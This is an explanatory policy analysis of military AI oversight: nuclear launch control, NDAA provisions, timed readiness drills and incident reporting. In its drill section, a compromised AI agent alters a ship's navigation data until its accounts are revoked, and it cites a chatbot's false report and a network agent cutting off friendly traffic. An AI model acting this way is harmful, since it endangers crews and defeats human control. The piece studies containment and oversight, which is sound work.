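On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had said this together. The statement is not a treaty, has no means of verification, and does not define "control". Russia was not a party to it. The statement would still make it awkward for either government to announce an automatic launch system, and officers on both sides can cite it if someone proposes one.

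The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write a similar rule into American law. Its version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, which also contains the fail-safe terms for autonomous weapons, would forbid the use of AI or autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023. The committee's text would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit, according to the Arms Control Association.

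The ban would rule out an automatic American version of Perimeter but would do little about false warnings. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, people held all the authority to launch, but the warnings they received were false. A president who ordered a strike because an AI had mistaken sunlight for missiles would have complied with the law, because a human made the decision. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy went further by promising human involvement in actions critical to informing the president as well as to carrying out the order. A later president can change that policy without asking Congress.

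The committee's proposal is not yet law. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9 on 12 June (MeriTalk, *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*). A vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed, 50 to 46, on 14 July because Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to military action against Iran. The House passed its own version by 219 to 206 on 22 July (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The next day, senators withdrew the motion to take up their version (BillTrack50, 2026).

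Negotiators from the two chambers have since been working on a compromise, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. In July, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold compared the two versions in *The NDAA* (2026) and found the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons much more detailed than the House's, but cautioned that the final text could differ substantially from both. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. In early December the final text was still unsettled. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new members are seated in January, it will lapse, and supporters of the ban will have to reintroduce it.

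## Training officers and testing whether a command is ready

A ship's crew may have printed code tables, a succession list and a plan for cutting off its AI, and still fail when they have to use them. An inspector can test for this by having testers take over one of the ship's systems and timing the crew's response. The inspector should set the pass marks before the test, because it is easy to excuse a poor result afterward.

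### What to measure

Testers should first measure how long the crew take to notice a compromised system. They should start the clock when they take over the system, not when an alarm sounds, and stop it when somebody tells the captain that an intruder may be responsible. Some crews will never notice, since in one of the weapon tests that GAO reviewed in 2018, testers worked inside a system for weeks without being detected.

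The inspector should also time how long it takes to withdraw an agent's permissions on every account, because an agent that has lost nine of its ten passwords can still act through the tenth. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill, would require the Pentagon to issue security standards for AI agents by 15 December 2027. The standards would have to cover revoking permissions and containing a compromised agent, but the bill doesn't limit how long either may take.

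Another measure is the share of tasks the crew can do by hand. The bill would require regular tests of whether operators can identify targets, judge threats and fire without autonomous systems, but it exempts human-supervised weapons that intercept urgent or massed attacks. The exemption probably covers Patriot, which misclassified a British jet as a missile in 2003. Crews of these weapons have the least time to think, so an inspector should test them anyway. The bill also calls for a study of how well people perform when their AI is taken away and how long lost skills take to return, which the research on airline pilots did not measure.

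Finally, the inspector should ask everyone on watch to write down, without conferring, who is in command. The answers must match the law as well as each other, because everyone could agree on the wrong officer. A May 2026 draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the defense secretary to name a single official accountable for the security of the department's networks. This suggests that lawmakers doubt everyone would name the same official today.

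Neither bill says what counts as a pass. One way to set a mark for the two timed measures is to work backwards from the harm:

time to notice + time to decide + time to withdraw permissions < time the intruder needs to do unacceptable harm

The agent in the earlier example acts every two seconds and needs 200 actions to do its full damage. If the captain can accept a quarter of that damage, the crew must stop the agent within 50 actions, or 100 seconds. Withdrawing its permissions takes 90 seconds, which leaves ten seconds to notice the attack and decide what to do. No crew could do that reliably, and more training would not help much. The captain should instead slow the agent down or give it less power.

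Tests need to include days when nothing is wrong and days with only an ordinary fault, so that inspectors can measure how often crews shut down systems needlessly. If inspectors measured only speed, they would reward crews for disconnecting everything at the first odd reading.

### A sample exercise

Suppose an inspector tests a destroyer during a 14-day patrol. The crew know that a test is possible but not when it will come or which system it will affect. Two officers on board know the plan and can stop the test if the ship is in danger.

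On the ninth day, testers take over the AI agent that manages the ship's network and begin altering navigation data. They would need an hour to alter all of it, and the inspector requires the crew to stop them within 30 minutes. Later that day, the inspector declares the captain wounded and asks the 24 people on watch who is in command. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
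|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover to first warning | | 19 minutes | |
| Warning to the captain's order | | 4 minutes | |
| Order to the last account closing | | 21 minutes | |
| Total time to stop the agent | 30 minutes | 44 minutes | Fail |
| Tasks done by hand | 16 of 20, including all 6 essential ones | 17 of 20, including 5 essential ones | Fail |
| People who named the executive officer | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 | Pass |
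| Healthy systems disconnected on the other 13 days | No more than 1 | 3 | Fail |

A careless inspector could have passed the ship on time by averaging how long the agent's ten accounts took to close. Nine closed within two minutes and the tenth took 21, for an average of 3.9 minutes, which would bring the total to just under 27 minutes. But the agent kept altering data through the tenth account until it closed, so the inspector should count the full 21 minutes instead of the average.

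That account was on a server ashore, in the shared network that Cyber Command protects. The crew had asked at once for it to be closed, then had to wait. More drills on the ship would not shorten that wait. Cyber Command would need to keep someone on duty who could act on a captain's request, or agree in advance that the captain could close the account.

The crew did more tasks by hand than the minimum, but they failed one essential task, identifying an approaching aircraft. Until they can do it, disconnecting the targeting software will leave the ship more vulnerable than the captain may have assumed, so the captain should want stronger evidence of an intruder first. The three mistaken disconnections also make the 19 minutes less impressive, because a crew that shuts down a healthy system about every four days will sometimes catch an intruder by luck.

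One exercise is weak evidence about a crew. A crew that would stop only half of such attacks in time has a one in four chance of passing two tests in a row. Running the same test on 30 ships would provide much more evidence about the fleet, and would quickly show whether other ships were waiting for the same server.

Failing should also have consequences. U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would keep high-risk military AI out of operations until a senior official confirmed in writing that it met certain conditions, including clear shutdown procedures, a fallback if it fails, and training. The conditions do not include a timed trial with a crew, so written procedures would apparently be enough.

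### What current exercises cover

On 27 April 2026 the Army held a half-day tabletop exercise in which an enemy's AI attacked faster than people could respond. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, an article by the Army's public affairs staff on EIN Presswire, gives the exercise's purpose as speeding up the adoption of AI agents for cyber defence. The organisers asked executives from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike to identify existing tools that could help. Because their companies sell such tools, the executives were unlikely to recommend that the Army practise working without them.

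Lt. Gen. Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, came away with 19 points for improvement, none of them a specific product. The Army planned to try promising tools within 30 to 90 days. An earlier exercise, in September 2025, brought together about 15 chief executives and led to projects on budgeting, supply chains and supplying AI to units in the field. Both exercises may have helped the Army choose tools, but the published account doesn't describe the Army's own agents failing or turning against it.

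RAND's exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France focused more on decisions. In each session, Shamir and colleagues had 15 to 20 senior officials play cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The players had to decide when the attacks went from a routine problem to a national crisis. They had no threshold agreed beforehand, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also lacked a basic assessment of which critical systems were exposed, so they could not tell what to protect first.

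In the second half, a rival model with the same abilities and few safety limits appeared. Anyone could download it, so the government could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company. The exercises involved civilian policymakers and provide little evidence of how officers would behave. However, a military headquarters could ask its staff the same question about thresholds and time how long they take to agree on an answer.

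No widely reported live exercise has made a unit keep fighting after losing its AI or finding that the AI could not be trusted, though one may have been held in secret. The lessons commanders have publicly discussed from the Air Force's large Pacific exercises concern related problems, mainly spreading out command and keeping supplies moving. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fail Today, Win Tomorrow* quotes Gen. David Allvin, then the service's chief, as saying that "failure is good—in training". Having a unit lose its AI in such an exercise would be worthwhile because the unit would probably fail at first and could learn from it.

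The Pentagon also inspects its networks through the Cyber Operational ReadinessAssessment programme. The Senate's defence bill would require yearly reports on the findings and a plan to extend the inspections to weapon platforms and industrial control systems. A commander should therefore not treat a good result for the office network as evidence about the weapons.

### How exercises mislead

Players usually know that an attack is coming. As with the intrusion detector discussed earlier, an alarm means far more to a crew who already expect an intruder. They would be right to act faster, but their response time would not show how quickly they would react on an ordinary day. Spreading the possible test dates over months, as tax inspectors and fire marshals can with their inspections, would reduce this problem.

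Organisers also have a strong reason to restore a network early. An exercise may bring thousands of people together for a week, and if the network fails on Monday and stays down, most of them will miss the training they came for. The recovery time in the final report may therefore be the time the organisers took to step in, not the time the unit needed. If they step in after three hours, the inspector should record that the unit needed more than three hours. It would be better to schedule the network failure for the end of the exercise, when it can last as long as the unit needs to recover.

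Even a well-run exercise teaches little if nobody else sees the results. In 2023 GAO found that Pentagon staff faced barriers to getting wargame data and that organisers did not share information about upcoming games. It also found that the services had no standard training or qualifications for people who run wargames. Eric Heginbotham, a researcher at MIT, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Pentagon had "a big problem" just collecting games' rules, outcomes and lessons and making them available to its own specialists.

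A list of ships that failed to notice an intruder would be valuable to an enemy, which is a good reason for secrecy but does not justify keeping the results from other captains with the same equipment. The problem extends beyond games. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the "slow and incomplete application" of lessons from recent wars to American training and doctrine.

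Units may also overstate their readiness when they report on themselves. The Senate's defence bill would have the Pentagon's inspector general spot-check reports about cyber forces, and the checks could be extended to the measures described here.

### Reporting incidents between exercises

Exercises can only test how crews handle faults that somebody has thought of, so reports of real failures could help by showing which faults to expect. No federal programme now monitors AI incidents comprehensively, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. Both defence bills would create an incident reporting system for the Pentagon, and MeriTalk reports that the House kept its version in the bill it passed in July.

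| | House committee draft, May 2026 | Senate committee bill, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | All of the department's AI, from development to use | Lethal autonomous weapons, and AI used in lethal targeting |
| What people must report | Harm, near misses, serious loss of performance, breaches of approved limits, and exploitable weaknesses | Malfunctions, odd behaviour, near misses, loss of operator control, and wrong choices of target even if nobody fired |
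| What happens next | An official decides whether the response should be local, programme-level or department-wide | The department analyses trends and shares lessons |

The House draft and the Senate version differ greatly in what they cover. The House draft would cover the chatbot's false report about the Chinese ship, because the report could easily have caused serious harm. The Senate version probably would not, since American forces were preparing to board the ship and the chatbot was not helping to choose a target for weapons. Only the House draft would cover an Army network agent that cut off friendly traffic.

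The House draft is also stricter. If a problem needs a department-wide response, officials must confirm that any planned fix is in place before units keep using the system. The draft has no exception for combat, so a captain who reports a fault could lose the system during a mission. That gives captains a reason to keep quiet or to describe the fault as local. Letting commanders keep using a faulty system for a short, recorded period would reduce that temptation.

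People who report mistakes also need protection. The Senate bill would require the Pentagon to model its system on aviation safety reporting where practicable. American pilots can report their own errors to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Under the House draft, reports would go to an official in the department that employs or pays the person reporting. The draft forbids retaliation "on the basis of that report alone". Wiley's lawyers think this wording may give contractors less protection than they hope for. They also find it unclear who would have to report, and expect some companies may become more reluctant to share unfinished models.

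A crew at sea would benefit most from a fast warning of attacks on other ships. The House draft calls for "prompt" reporting and lets the official issue alerts, but neither version sets a deadline in hours.

Neither version requires units to record how long they use each system. Twelve failures in 1,000 hours is about one every 83 hours, so a captain should plan for one on any long patrol, while twelve in a million hours would hardly matter for planning. Without the hours, Congress would receive the same count of twelve failures in both cases, and an inspector could not tell which systems to test first.
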